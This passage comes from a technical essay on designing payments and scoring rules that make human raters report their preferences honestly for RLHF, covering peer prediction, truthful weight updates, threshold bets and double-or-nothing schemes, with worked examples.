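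New raters also gain weight slowly. Hao and Duan prove that a more accurate new rater overtakes an established one within ln(r)/(ηΔ) rounds, where r is the ratio of their starting weights and Δ is the gap between their average losses. They describe this as quick, but with ten raters and 10,000 rounds, a new rater who starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has an average loss 0.035 lower could need about 4,600 rounds.

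If recording errors reverse 10% of verdicts at random, a rater who puts the chance of A at 0.7 should report 0.66, the chance that the recorded verdict will be A. A developer who knows the error rate can convert 0.66 back to 0.7. In general, the 2026 paper shows that an error rate of at most ε shifts the best report by at most ε and adds at most 2ε to the average regret. For ε = 0.1, that bound is 0.2 a round, close to the 0.25 that a learner could guarantee by always reporting 0.5.

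The model also learns the panel's habits. If panel members choose longer answers regardless of quality, raters who predict this are given more weight, and their forecasts then favour longer answers on pairs the panel never sees.

### Pairs chosen because of earlier reports

Raters can gain by misreporting if the panel votes only where they disagree, which is where a developer with a small panel budget will be tempted to use it. Suppose two raters have equal shares, and the panel votes only if one report is above 0.5 and the other below. The first rater puts the probability at 0.55 and expects the second to report 0.9. If the first rater reports 0.55, the panel doesn't vote and the shares stay equal. If the first rater reports 0.49 instead, the panel votes, and the first rater expects the second to lose more. With η = 0.3, the first rater's expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.509. Choosing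 the panel's comparisons at random removes this incentive, because no report can then make a vote more likely.

Reports can also influence later pairs through the model. In Hao and Duan's mechanism, the model trained on one round's reports generates the responses for the next. A rater who forecasts well on questions of style but badly on mathematics would benefit if future pairs differed mainly in style, and might distort a report to make that happen. A developer can prevent this by generating all the pairs for a project before collecting any reports, but later versions of the model would then be trained on responses from an older one.

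Because of the feedback, low regret also means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best rater on the pairs that came up. If the developer had followed that rater from the start, the model would have produced different pairs, and the bound doesn't compare the learner with that alternative.

### Raters who plan ahead

Under the weighted-score update, a rater who looks two rounds ahead may gain by reporting something other than their true belief. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, a rater believes 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while their only rival reports 0.4 and then 0. The rater expects to gain in both rounds. But the share at stake in a round is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the rater's share, and this is largest when the two shares are equal. The rater therefore wants to avoid a large change in their share in the first round. With η = 0.3, their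 best first report is about 0.698, which raises their expected share after two rounds by about three parts in ten million. Freeman and colleagues left open whether other cases offer larger gains.

In 2025, Komiyama and colleagues removed the problem with a mechanism that is exactly truthful for raters who care about any future round or any mixture of future rounds. It replaces shares with lotteries. For each past round, the mechanism picks one rater at random and gives them a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is their loss in that round. It then follows the rater with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next choice. A lower loss in one round reduces a rater's chance of a point for that round and doesn't affect the lotteries for other rounds, so raters gain nothing by planning ahead.

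However, the regret bound is higher, of order √(TK) log T instead of √(T ln K). For 100 raters, √K is 10, while √(ln K) is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly truthful mechanism for such raters can avoid the factor of √K. Their bound rises to order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T if the developer pays for only one report per round, but paying one more rater, chosen at random, brings it back to √(TK) log T.

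The result also assumes that raters regard the rounds as independent. This is doubtful for preferences, because the same tastes affect many verdicts. Suppose a rival always backs the shorter answer. If the panel likes short answers, the rival will win round after round, and nobody else will have much chance of being selected. So a rater who cares about being selected later should report as though the panel will dislike short answers, even if they believe the opposite. Komiyama and colleagues use a similar example to show why they need the assumption.

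Hao and Duan's proof relies on it too. Suppose our rater thinks the panel will choose the pocket-money story with probability 0.7. They also think that a panel that chooses it shares their tastes, so they would end up with twice as much weight after later rounds as they would if the panel chose the formula. To maximize their expected final weight, they should count the first case double and report 1.4 / (1.4 + 0.3), or about 0.82, which is a large distortion, unlike the earlier ones.

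A developer can avoid these problems by paying raters for each judged pair according to the Brier loss of their report, and by making sure that weight brings them no benefit. Payments for different pairs add up, so for a rater who values money linearly, links between rounds don't change the best report. The learner then doesn't need a truthful update. Freeman and colleagues note that Hedge can achieve regret of order ln K for K raters if it averages the reports and uses Brier loss, and this regret doesn't grow with the number of rounds. With a step size of 1/2, the bound is 2 ln K, or about 4.6 in total for ten raters, compared with about 300 over 10,000 rounds for the weighted-score update. But if the platform gives its highest-weighted raters more work or better pay, raters will again have a reason to compete for weight.

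## What can be guaranteed when nothing ever settles the comparison?

Scoring raters against a panel moves the problem to the panel, whose members are raters too. On a question of taste, they can be checked only against other people's opinions. Peer prediction works within this limit by paying each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes it among the ways of getting honest feedback for RLHF when nobody can observe a true answer.

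### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two raters 1 each if they give the same answer and 0 if they don't. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in 2004 in a computer game for labelling images. In *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) state exactly when honesty is an equilibrium under this scheme, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Every rater must think that a peer is more likely to give the rater's own honest answer than any other.

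Raters with unusual tastes break this condition. Suppose everyone knows that either 80% or 50% of people prefer the pocket-money story, A, and considers the two cases equally likely. A rater who prefers A treats their own taste as evidence for the 80% case and expects a peer to choose A with probability 0.68. A rater who prefers B still expects a peer to choose A with probability 0.59. That rater expects to earn 0.59 by answering A and 0.41 by answering B, so they answer A, and the developer never learns that anyone liked the formula.

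Even when the condition holds, raters can earn more by all ticking A without reading the outputs than by all answering honestly. If everyone else always ticks A, a rater who does the same earns the full payment every time. Honest raters earn less because they sometimes disagree with each other.

The classical peer prediction method, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, addresses the first problem. The developer converts each answer into the forecast that an honest rater with that answer would make, and scores the forecast against a peer's answer. In the example, "A" counts as a forecast of 0.68 that the peer chooses A, and "B" as a forecast of 0.59. Under the Brier rule, a rater who prefers B now has an expected loss about 0.01 lower if they answer "B" than if they answer "A". But the developer has to know roughly what each kind of rater believes about the others. Frongillo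 and Witkowski prove that every scheme that collects one answer to one question from each rater is a version of this method. Such schemes divide raters' beliefs into power diagrams, as payments against an outcome do.

### A cut-off that drifts

These results assume that a rater's private impression is always one of the answers on the form. Real raters perceive far more than the form allows them to report. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, analyzed the case where raters perceive quality on a continuum but must answer "high" or "low". Their example is grading essays, but it could equally be grading single responses from a language model.

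Each rater's impression of an item, called a signal, is the item's quality, which is the same for everyone, plus a personal error. Quality and error both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer announces a cut-off, and raters should answer "high" if their signal is above it.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.1. If raters could see only which side of it an item fell on, output agreement would work well. A rater who saw "high" would expect a peer to agree with probability 0.64, and one who saw "low" with probability 0.69. But a rater who sees a signal of 0.11 expects a peer's signal to average only half that, 0.055, because half of the variation in signals is personal error. The chance that the peer's signal is above 0.1 is then about 48.5%, so the rater is more likely to match by answering "low", even though they should answer "high".

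The same reasoning applies to everyone with a signal below 0.2, because half of such a signal is below 0.1. So if everyone else uses a cut-off of 0.1, the best cut-off for one rater is 0.2, and if everyone else moves to 0.2, the best cut-off becomes 0.4. Suppose a tenth of the raters switch to the best reply to the current cut-off in each round. The average cut-off then grows by 10% a round. After 32 rounds it has passed 2, and the share of items that raters call "high" has fallen from 47% to about 7%. Eventually everyone answers "low" to everything. A cut-off slightly below 0 drifts the other way, until everyone answers "high".

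A cut-off of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, since a rater with any positive signal expects a peer's signal to be positive too. But it is unstable, because any small error starts the drift. Frongillo and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't expect to see an unstable equilibrium in practice, and conclude that in this example output agreement goes from useful to "entirely useless".

That conclusion depends on the bell curve. If items instead fall into two well-separated groups, good and bad, few signals lie near the boundary, and a cut-off between the groups can be stable. The conclusion also depends on raters responding to the incentive. At a signal of 0.11, answering "low" raises the chance of payment from 48.5% to 51.5%, a difference nobody would notice on one item. The paper has no experiments with people, so it shows which way the incentive pushes raters but not how quickly real raters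 would respond.

### Taking away credit for chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 multi-task mechanism removes the reward for always giving the same answer. It pays a rater 1 for matching a peer on the same item and deducts 1 if the rater's answer matches the peer's answer on a different item. Someone who always says "high" matches equally often in both comparisons and so earns nothing on average.

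With this deduction, "high" is the better answer whenever a rater's signal makes a peer's "high" more likely than usual. At a cut-off of 0.1, peers call 47.2% of items "high". The rater at 0.11 estimates a 48.5% chance that a peer will say "high", so "high" is now the best answer. But it is also the best answer for a rater at 0.09, who should say "low". When peers use a cut-off of 0.1, a rater does best with a cut-off of about 0.027, so the cut-off drifts toward 0 and stays there.

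This is much better than everyone giving the same answer, but the developer can't choose what "high" means. In the Gaussian model, half of all items end up on each side regardless of the instructions, so a teacher who wanted to fail only the worst tenth of essays could not do it this way.

Frongillo and colleagues find the same equilibrium for two more elaborate mechanisms. One is the robust Bayesian truth serum, which also collects predictions and is described below. Under this mechanism, the cut-off returns to 0 faster in the Gaussian model. The other, determinant-based mutual information, uses two raters' answers to four items. It splits the items into two pairs, counts each combination of answers in a two-by-two table for each pair, and pays the product of the two tables' determinants. If either rater always gives the same answer, both determinants are zero. This mechanism has strong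 guarantees when raters perceive only "high" or "low", but when their perceptions lie on a continuum, it has the same possible cut-offs as the multi-task mechanism.

A skewed distribution moves the stable cut-off toward its longer tail. With three well-separated groups of items, the multi-task mechanism has two stable cut-offs, one in each gap. In both cases, the items and the raters determine the stable cut-offs, and the developer can at most choose among them.

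### Three levels mapped to two

Giving raters more than two possible answers lets the developer have some choice over the final cut-off. Suppose raters answer "low", "medium" or "high", and the developer applies the multi-task payment to exact matches. If the variance of personal errors is half that of quality, one stable pair of cut-offs lies at about −0.5 and 0.5. The developer can merge "medium" with "high", which puts the final cut-off at −0.5, or with "low", which puts it at 0.5. In the second case about 34% of items count as "high", a split that would not have been stable if raters had been given only two answers.

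This works only if raters are fairly precise. When the variance of errors is more than two-thirds of the variance of quality, as in the earlier example, raters stop using "medium" and the cut-off returns to 0. Even precise raters can end up using only two of the three levels if they start far from the stable pair.

Four levels with credit for near misses are sturdier. The developer counts two answers as matching if they are the same or next to each other on the scale. With errors as variable as quality, the stable cut-offs are about −0.73, 0 and 0.73, so the developer can arrange for 30%, 50% or 70% of items to count as "high". (Near-miss credit is no use with three levels. "Medium" is next to everything, so it always matches on both items and always earns zero.)

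The developer still has to choose the cut-offs from a short list, which is determined by the raters' information. If the raters can be scored against a panel's vote, the developer can use payments to put the cut-offs anywhere.

### One comparison scored against two others

A comparison also collects only one bit, but its natural cut-off is the one the developer wants. Let a rater's signal be how much better A seems than B. Swapping the labels A and B flips the signal's sign, so when only the responses themselves distinguish the two, signals are symmetric around 0. The developer wants raters to choose A exactly when the signal is above 0, which is the midpoint. Being limited to the midpoint, a nuisance when raters grade essays, is therefore no loss when they compare them.

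*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) describes a way to pay for comparisons that uses three raters and three items. Suppose C is a third explanation of compound interest, built around a table. Our rater compares A with B, a second rater compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. When our rater chooses A, they receive 2 if the second rater prefers C to B and lose 2 if the third prefers C to A. When our rater chooses B, they lose 2 if the second rater prefers C to B and receive 2 if the third prefers C to A.

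The reasoning is that if A seems better than B, then A is probably strong and B probably weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. A rater who prefers A, and gives C a 0.6 chance of beating B and a 0.4 chance of beating A, expects to earn 0.4 by reporting that preference and to lose 0.4 by choosing B. If all raters ignore the responses and tick whichever is listed first, the bonus and the penalty cancel, so they earn nothing.

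The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the share who prefer A to C is larger than either majority. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. For example, two reward gaps of 0.85 give 70% each, and the combined gap of 1.7 gives 85%. The proof also assumes that raters have no reason to favour either item before seeing them. Under these assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium. It pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that, up to scaling and terms the rater can't affect, this is the only payment that works whenever the second rater is more likely than the third to agree with the first.

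Completing the triples adds a moderate amount of work. A developer who already has a list of pairs to compare needs at most six times as many comparisons.

One test of the payment used complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women, selected by age, region and time spent on the task so that their tastes would be similar. With their real rankings, over 75% had a positive average payment, compared with about half when everyone's answers were replaced with random ones. Replacing only one person's answers with random ones also lowered that person's pay. A second test, on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, used the same formula differently. In this version, people get a bonus for matching a friend and a penalty for matching a stranger on whether they listened to Lady Gaga. The average payment was 0.37 for real answers and close to zero for random ones.

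Nobody in either data set was paid by the formula, so the tests can't show how people would respond to it. Comparing honest answers with random ones is also a weak test, because a strategic rater would look for answers that pay more than honest ones.

### Agreement over whole rankings

The 2024 proof assumes that a rater's private information is a single bit, the same assumption that caused trouble for output agreement. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*. In their model, raters may have detailed impressions of every response but report only a ranking.

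The payment is based on Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. For every pair of responses, a rater gains a point if a peer ranks them in the same order and loses a point otherwise. If the rater ranks A, C, B and the peer ranks C, A, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is 1. With only two responses, this is output agreement with payments of 1 and −1.

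Output agreement works here because of the symmetry between the two items. Chen and colleagues assume that before anyone reads the responses, each order of quality is as likely as its mirror image, and that every rater is more likely to perceive two responses in the right order than with their places swapped. Take any possible set of true qualities. Let r be the probability of exactly what our rater perceived, and r′ the probability of the same impressions with A and B swapped. Let s and s′ be the corresponding probabilities for a peer who sees A and B in the same order as our rater. The chance that the peer agrees, minus the chance that the peer disagrees, is proportional to the average of

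(r − r′)(s − s′)

over all the possible qualities. If the truth favours the order both raters saw, both brackets are positive. If it favours the opposite order, both are negative. The product is positive either way, so a peer is always more likely to agree than to disagree.

This holds even when the preference is faint. Suppose our rater thinks there is a 52% chance that A is better, and that peers pick the better response 70% of the time. A peer then chooses A with probability 0.52 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.3, or 50.8%. The rater at 0.11 in the grading example didn't have this assurance, because the cut-off wasn't at the midpoint.

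If the peers are honest, an honest ranking is also at least as likely as any other ranking to reach any given target score. This property, called stochastic dominance, is stronger than having the highest expected score. The proof turns a dishonest ranking into an honest one by swapping neighbouring items, and shows that no swap makes the distribution of scores worse. Risk-averse raters therefore have no reason to distort their answers, although they would under the Brier rule. Raters who only need to reach the minimum score for being rehired have no reason to do so either. When raters see different sets of responses, the developer has to score each rater against one randomly drawn peer, because adding up scores from several peers can destroy the guarantee.

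The assumptions allow some raters to be more careful than others, but all raters must perceive the same underlying order. A rater who knows that children like stories has a reason to expect others to choose A, whatever their own view. Even if they slightly prefer B, a payment for agreement gives them a reason to choose A. Changing the scoring formula may not help. When the swap condition fails, there are cases in which honesty is not an equilibrium under any fixed rule that scores a ranking only against a peer's and rewards the right order when the peer is perfectly informed.

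In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, honest rankings earned more across the whole range of scores. On the sushi data, which may not satisfy them, the real rankings usually did better than altered ones, though not at every score. The average payment fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking further. They also measured how sharply expected pay falls as a simulated rater becomes noisier, relative to the random variation in the payment. On this measure, the Kendall tau mechanism beat all six alternatives, including the bonus-penalty payment.

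### Does the drift still threaten comparisons?

Neither paper on comparisons examines drift, but the Gaussian model can be extended to them. The calculations here are not in the papers.

Suppose raters lean slightly toward the first response and choose the second only if it seems better by at least 0.1. If all raters see the responses in the same order, plain agreement makes the lean grow, just as it did for grades, until everyone chooses the first response. If the developer shuffles the order separately for each rater, half of a rater's peers lean toward one response and half toward the other. The two leans cancel, so the best cut-off is 0 whatever the others do. Chen and colleagues also recommend shuffling, because without it everyone could submit the same fixed ranking and earn the maximum.

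The bonus-penalty payment corrects this lean even without shuffling. A rater who finds A a little better than B expects the second rater to favour C over B, and the third to favour A over C by the same amount. Whatever finite cut-off the other two share, the second is then more likely to choose C than the third is. The first rater's best reply is again to choose A whenever the signal is above 0.

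Shuffling the responses can't hide their features, such as which one is shorter. If raters choose the shorter one unless the longer seems better by 0.1, paying them for agreement widens that margin until they choose by length alone. Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the general problem, known as "cheap signals", with the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. They suggest rephrasing the responses for each rater as well as shuffling them, but rephrasing an explanation may make it better or worse.

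The bonus-penalty payment has this weakness too. If honest raters pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, their average payment is 0.24. If they all choose the shorter response instead, they never contradict each other, and the average rises to 0.67. Raters only need to notice that the quick answer gets paid more often for this to happen, even if they never conspire.

### An answer and a prediction

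A rater with a minority taste can answer honestly without being penalized if the developer asks for both the rater's own choice and a prediction of other people's choices. Prelec introduced this method in 2004 as the Bayesian truth serum. One score rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted on average, and a second rewards accurate predictions. People tend to treat their own view as evidence about everyone's, so a rater expects others to underestimate how many people share that view, and therefore expects an honest answer to score well.

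The original guarantee requires an infinite number of raters, as Frongillo and Witkowski point out. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version, from 2012, works with three. To score one rater, it uses two others, a reference rater and a peer. It takes the reference rater's prediction of how likely someone is to choose A, and raises it by a fixed amount if the rater being scored answers A or lowers it by the same amount if they answer B. The rater's score comes from applying the Brier rule to the adjusted prediction, with the peer's choice as the outcome. The rater therefore does best to answer A if they think the reference prediction is too low, and B if they think it is too high.

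The table covers the earlier case in which either 80% or 50% of people prefer A. The fourth column combines our rater's taste with the reference rater's.

| Our rater prefers | Reference rater prefers | Reference prediction for A | Chance that the peer chooses A | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.68 | 0.72 | A |
| A | B | 0.59 | 0.62 | A |
| B | A | 0.68 | 0.62 | B |
| B | B | 0.59 | 0.54 | B |

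Our rater doesn't know whether the reference rater prefers A or B, but the honest answer is best either way. The reference prediction reflects one person's taste, and our rater can always improve it by adding their own taste. Raters who prefer B now say so, even though they still expect most people to choose A. Each rater also receives a Brier score for their own prediction, so the mechanism collects a probabilistic report along with the choice.

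The developer doesn't need to know the 80% and 50%, but the raters do, and they must all agree on them. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, show that the extra question is unavoidable when the developer knows nothing about the raters' shared beliefs, because no payment based on answers alone can then make honesty an equilibrium in every case. Real raters may not share beliefs about the population, and the studies of people's forecasts described earlier suggest that many would just predict that about two-thirds agree with them.

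### Finding the best rater without an outcome

The expert-learning results need a score that ranks raters when there is no outcome, and the truth serum seems to provide one. Cvitanić and colleagues show that when everyone is honest, a rater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true state, apart from a linear rescaling. They also prove that any honest mechanism whose scores depend only on those probabilities must rank raters in the same order.

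However, the "state of affairs" here is the distribution of opinion. In the running example, raters who prefer A gave a probability of 0.62 to the case where 80% of people prefer A, and raters who prefer B gave it 0.29. If that case is true, the first group gets the higher score on this pair, though its members read the responses no more carefully. If the true share is 50%, the second group does. Over many pairs, a learner that trusted these scores would favour raters whose tastes are good evidence about the population's tastes.

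A developer could instead run the weighted-score update with a randomly drawn rater's choice as the outcome y. The regret bound would then compare the learner with the rater who best predicts other raters' choices. As with a panel, this would include predicting any shared habit of choosing by length.

But the update's honesty guarantee would fail because raters would influence the outcomes. Suppose a rater prefers A and every rival has forecast A with probability 0.9. If the rater's choice serves as the rivals' outcome, choosing B raises each rival's loss from 0.01 to 0.81 and increases the rater's share of the weight. Peer prediction avoids this by assuming that raters care only about their own payments. *Carrot and Stick* explicitly excludes raters who want to reduce other people's rewards or distort the final ranking.

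### Effort as well as honesty

In most of these models, each rater receives a signal without effort. In practice, a rater has to read two responses to get one, and the payment has to reward that effort. On a pair that divides people 70 to 30, careful raters match each other only 58% of the time, as calculated earlier. If output agreement pays ten cents for a match, reading therefore earns 0.8 cents more than flipping a coin. The gain is about four cents on a pair that divides people 95 to 5, and zero on any pair if the other raters are flipping coins.

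In 2025, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan set out to treat the two problems together for RLHF in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*. In their model, a rater chooses how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully, and the assumptions about preferences mirror those used to train reward models. They define three properties a good mechanism should have. The first, uninformed equilibrium incompatibility, concerns equilibria in which raters answer without information, such as everyone ticking A. The second is a version of the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium, and the third, effort competitiveness, concerns raters' effort. They also propose a mechanism, Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they "hope to prove" it can satisfy all three.

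## Can bets, skips or confidence levels replace a stated probability?

Peer prediction has to work without an outcome. When a panel votes on some of the pairs, a developer can learn about a rater's probability by asking for a number, or by offering the rater a bet on the panel's vote and seeing whether they take it.

Bets can replace stated probabilities because every proper scoring rule, apart from technical exceptions, is a weighted sum of yes-or-no decisions. Shuford, Albert and Massengill found this for smooth rules in 1966, and Schervish gave a general form in 1989. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) builds scoring rules and several other statistical measures from these decisions.

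### A scoring rule as a sum of decisions

Suppose someone acts as though A will win whenever their reported probability p is at least some threshold t. Acting costs them t if B wins, and failing to act costs them 1 − t if A wins. Their loss, called the elementary loss at threshold t, is

L_t(p, y) = 1 − t if y = 1 and p < t; t if y = 0 and p ≥ t; and 0 otherwise.

With these costs, a person whose belief is exactly t expects to lose t(1 − t) either way, so t is the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. A proper scoring rule adds up the elementary losses over all thresholds:

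S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ w(t) L_t(p, y) dt.

The nonnegative weight w(t) sets how much each threshold t counts. The Brier loss gives every threshold a weight of 2. If p = 0.7 and y = 1, only thresholds above 0.7 contribute, and the loss is the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0.7 to 1, which is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If y = 0, only thresholds up to 0.7 contribute, and the loss is the integral of 2t from 0 to 0.7, which is 0.49. The logarithmic loss has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. An ordinary binary choice puts all the weight on the threshold 1/2.

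Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting twice a forecaster's average elementary loss against the threshold. The height of this "Murphy curve" at 1/2 is the forecaster's error rate, and the area under it is the average Brier loss. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere is better under every proper rule. The curves of Xenia and Yusuf, the two raters from the earlier example, cross. At 1/2, Yusuf's is slightly lower (0.24 against 0.25). At 0.75, if each favours A and B equally often, Xenia's is lower (0.15 against 0.24). A form that offers only "A" and "B" therefore compares them near the threshold that suits Yusuf best.

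### Asking for a bet

A developer can use a bet to ask whether a rater's probability reaches any given threshold: "Would you back A if you gain 1 when the panel agrees and lose 3 when it does not?" A rater who believes the panel will prefer A with probability b expects to gain b − 3(1 − b) = 4b − 3, so accepting is worthwhile when b is at least 0.75. For a general threshold t, the rater gains 1 − t if the panel prefers A and loses t if it prefers B, so the expected gain is b − t.

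One such bet shows only whether the rater's belief is above or below t. But the developer can measure the rater's Brier loss from a set of bets by drawing t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 for each bet, announcing it before the rater answers, and recording twice the elementary loss. The table shows the results at different thresholds for our rater, whose belief for the pocket-money story is 0.7.

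| Threshold t | Gain if panel prefers A | Loss if panel prefers B | Rater's answer | Recorded loss if A wins | Recorded loss if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Accept | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Accept | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Decline | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Decline | 0.2 | 0 |

Averaged over all thresholds, the recorded loss is 0.09 if A wins and 0.49 if B wins, which are exactly the Brier losses for a reported probability of 0.7. The developer gets an unbiased estimate of these losses from one bit per pair, without ever seeing the 0.7. The rater has no reason to answer dishonestly, because their answer can't change the threshold. Most answers are also easy. A rater who isn't sure whether their belief is 0.65 or 0.75 still knows how to answer when the threshold is 0.2 or 0.9.

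Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, prove that this estimate is unbiased for a classifier that hides its probabilities. They also work out its price. With y = 1, a hidden probability of p adds a variance of

(4/3)(1 − p)³ − (1 − p)⁴

to the Brier loss of one example. This is never more than 1/3, and it reaches 1/3 only when the classifier was certain and wrong. For the logarithmic loss, the extra variance is 1/p − 1 − (log p)², which has no upper limit: at p = 0.01 it is already about 78. It stays below 1 on average if the classifier is calibrated. For classifiers that make confident mistakes, they recommend drawing more of the thresholds near 0 and 1 and reweighting the results.

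### What a learner can do with random bets

Using these bets to compare raters extends the paper, as do the calculations that follow. With ordinary binary choices, a learner favored Yusuf, who makes fewer errors, although Xenia has the better probabilities. With random bets, it favors Xenia, because her recorded loss averages 0.1475 and his averages 0.1824. If their losses are independent, her advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 700 scored pairs, compared with about 260 with stated probabilities.

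The weighted-score update also works with the recorded losses. A rater's next share falls linearly with their own recorded loss, so a rater who wants a larger expected share should answer each bet honestly. A single recorded loss can be as high as 2, which doubles the regret bound to 4√(T ln K). The benchmark is again the Brier loss of the best rater's beliefs, which a fixed cut at 1/2 could not provide. However, the update only identifies which raters to trust, not their probabilities for particular pairs, so Xenia can receive most of the weight without her 0.95 ever being recorded.

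Random bets can also produce training labels that average out correctly, even when every rater wants to be right. If all the raters believe 0.7 and each gets a separate threshold drawn evenly between 0 and 1, about 70% of them accept the bet, because each threshold has a 0.7 probability of being below 0.7. With acceptances counted as 1 and refusals as 0, the average label equals the average belief. The labels therefore train the reward model toward the same result as stated probabilities would, but a developer who collects only three to five labels per pair still learns little about any one pair.

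Follow-up bets could halve the range of possible beliefs each time, but they also give raters a reason to lie. Suppose a rater believes 0.6 and the first bet is at 0.5. Accepting brings an expected gain of 0.1, but the developer then offers a bet at 0.75, which isn't worth taking. The rater does better by declining the first bet, because the developer then offers one at 0.25, with an expected gain of 0.35. Drawing the thresholds independently of earlier answers removes this incentive.

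### Classifiers and people

Plaud and colleagues experimented on language models, whose threshold for choosing an answer is easy to adjust. Some providers let users add a constant to the score of any word the model might produce. Subtracting log 3, about 1.1, from the score of "A" makes the model answer "A" only if it originally gave "A" a probability of at least 0.75. The researchers tried this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose actual probabilities they could look up for comparison. With one query per question, they corrected the models' over- or underconfidence nearly as well as with the full probabilities, achieving over 98% of the improvement on average. A method that first reconstructed the hidden probabilities needed five or six queries per question to do as well.

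Estimating how miscalibrated a model is takes more examples when the probabilities are hidden. By the paper's upper bounds, reducing the squared error of that estimate tenfold then takes about 316 times as many examples, compared with 32 times when the probabilities are visible.

A developer who uses a language model as a rater could apply the method as it stands. Extending it to human raters is an inference that these experiments did not test. The mathematics carries over if a person accepts a bet exactly when b is at least t, but the developer can't set a person's threshold directly and can only try to influence it through the stakes. Someone who minds a loss twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain will accept an even bet only when b is above 2/3, so the developer would record them as less confident than they are.

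Experimental economists have a way around this. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a procedure for finding out what something is worth to a person: the person names a price, and a random draw then decides whether they trade, and at what price. Karni adapted the idea to probabilities in 2009. The rater states p, and the experimenter draws a number r between 0 and 1. If r is at most p, the rater wins a prize if the panel prefers A. Otherwise they enter a lottery that gives them the same prize with probability r. Their overall chance of winning is

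pb + (1 − p²)/2 = (1 + b²)/2 − (p − b)²/2,

which is highest at p = b. Our rater wins with probability 0.745 by reporting 0.7, 0.725 by reporting 0.5 and 0.70 by reporting 1. The last term is half the Brier penalty for misreporting.

The one-bit version of the lottery is a question most people could answer: "Would you rather win the prize if the panel prefers A, or have a 75% chance of winning it?" Raters can't lose anything, and as with Hossain and Okui's fixed prize, their attitude to risk doesn't change the best answer. The developer can still compute the elementary loss from the answer, the threshold and the panel's vote. None of this shows how well people follow such incentives in the laboratory.

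### Double or nothing

With random bets, every rater is asked about every pair. Many forms instead let raters skip a pair or say roughly how sure they are, and payments can make these coarser answers honest too. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed payments for crowd workers who answer factual questions. The payments depend only on the golden questions hidden among the rest. Workers should answer when their confidence (the probability they give to their preferred answer) is above a threshold T, and otherwise tick "I'm not sure".

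The payment starts small and is multiplied by 1/T for each correct answer to a scored question. A skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 1/2, for example, a payment that starts at 10 cents reaches 80 cents after correct answers to three scored questions. Answering a question with confidence c multiplies the expected payment by c/T, so answering raises it only if c is above T. A choice between two responses needs a T above 1/2, because a rater's confidence in the response they favor is never below 1/2.

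A rule that wipes out everything for one mistake looks harsh, and a developer might hope for something milder. Shah and Zhou prove that nothing milder works if the developer accepts one modest condition, which they call the no-free-lunch axiom: a worker who gets every attempted scored question wrong receives nothing. The proof starts from a worker with confidence exactly T, who must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Whatever happened on the other questions, this requires

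T × (payment if correct) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped.

If a worker gets one question wrong and skips another, they receive nothing under the axiom, so the right-hand side is zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero. A worker with one wrong answer therefore earns nothing even if the other answer is correct, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of questions. The same equation then fixes the multiplier for correct answers at 1/T.

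A developer who drops the axiom can add up payments instead, for instance 1 point for a correct answer, T for a skip and 0 for a mistake. This rule is also incentive compatible, but it pays more to people who do no work. Suppose the top payment is 80 cents, T is 2/3 and three questions count. Someone who guesses on all of them expects 10 cents under the multiplying rule and 40 cents under the adding rule. Someone who skips them all gets about 24 cents under the multiplying rule and 53 cents under the adding rule. Shah and Zhou prove that no incentive-compatible rule pays guessers less than their multiplying rule does, and that any such rule must pay something to people who skip everything.

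### Degrees of confidence

The same construction covers several levels of confidence. In one experiment, workers looked at photographs and decided whether each showed the Golden Gate Bridge. The form offered two levels besides "I don't know", with these multipliers:

| Answer | Multiplier if correct | Multiplier if wrong | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure | 1.5 | 0 | Above 0.83 |
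| Moderately sure | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| I don't know | 1 | 1 | Below 0.56 |

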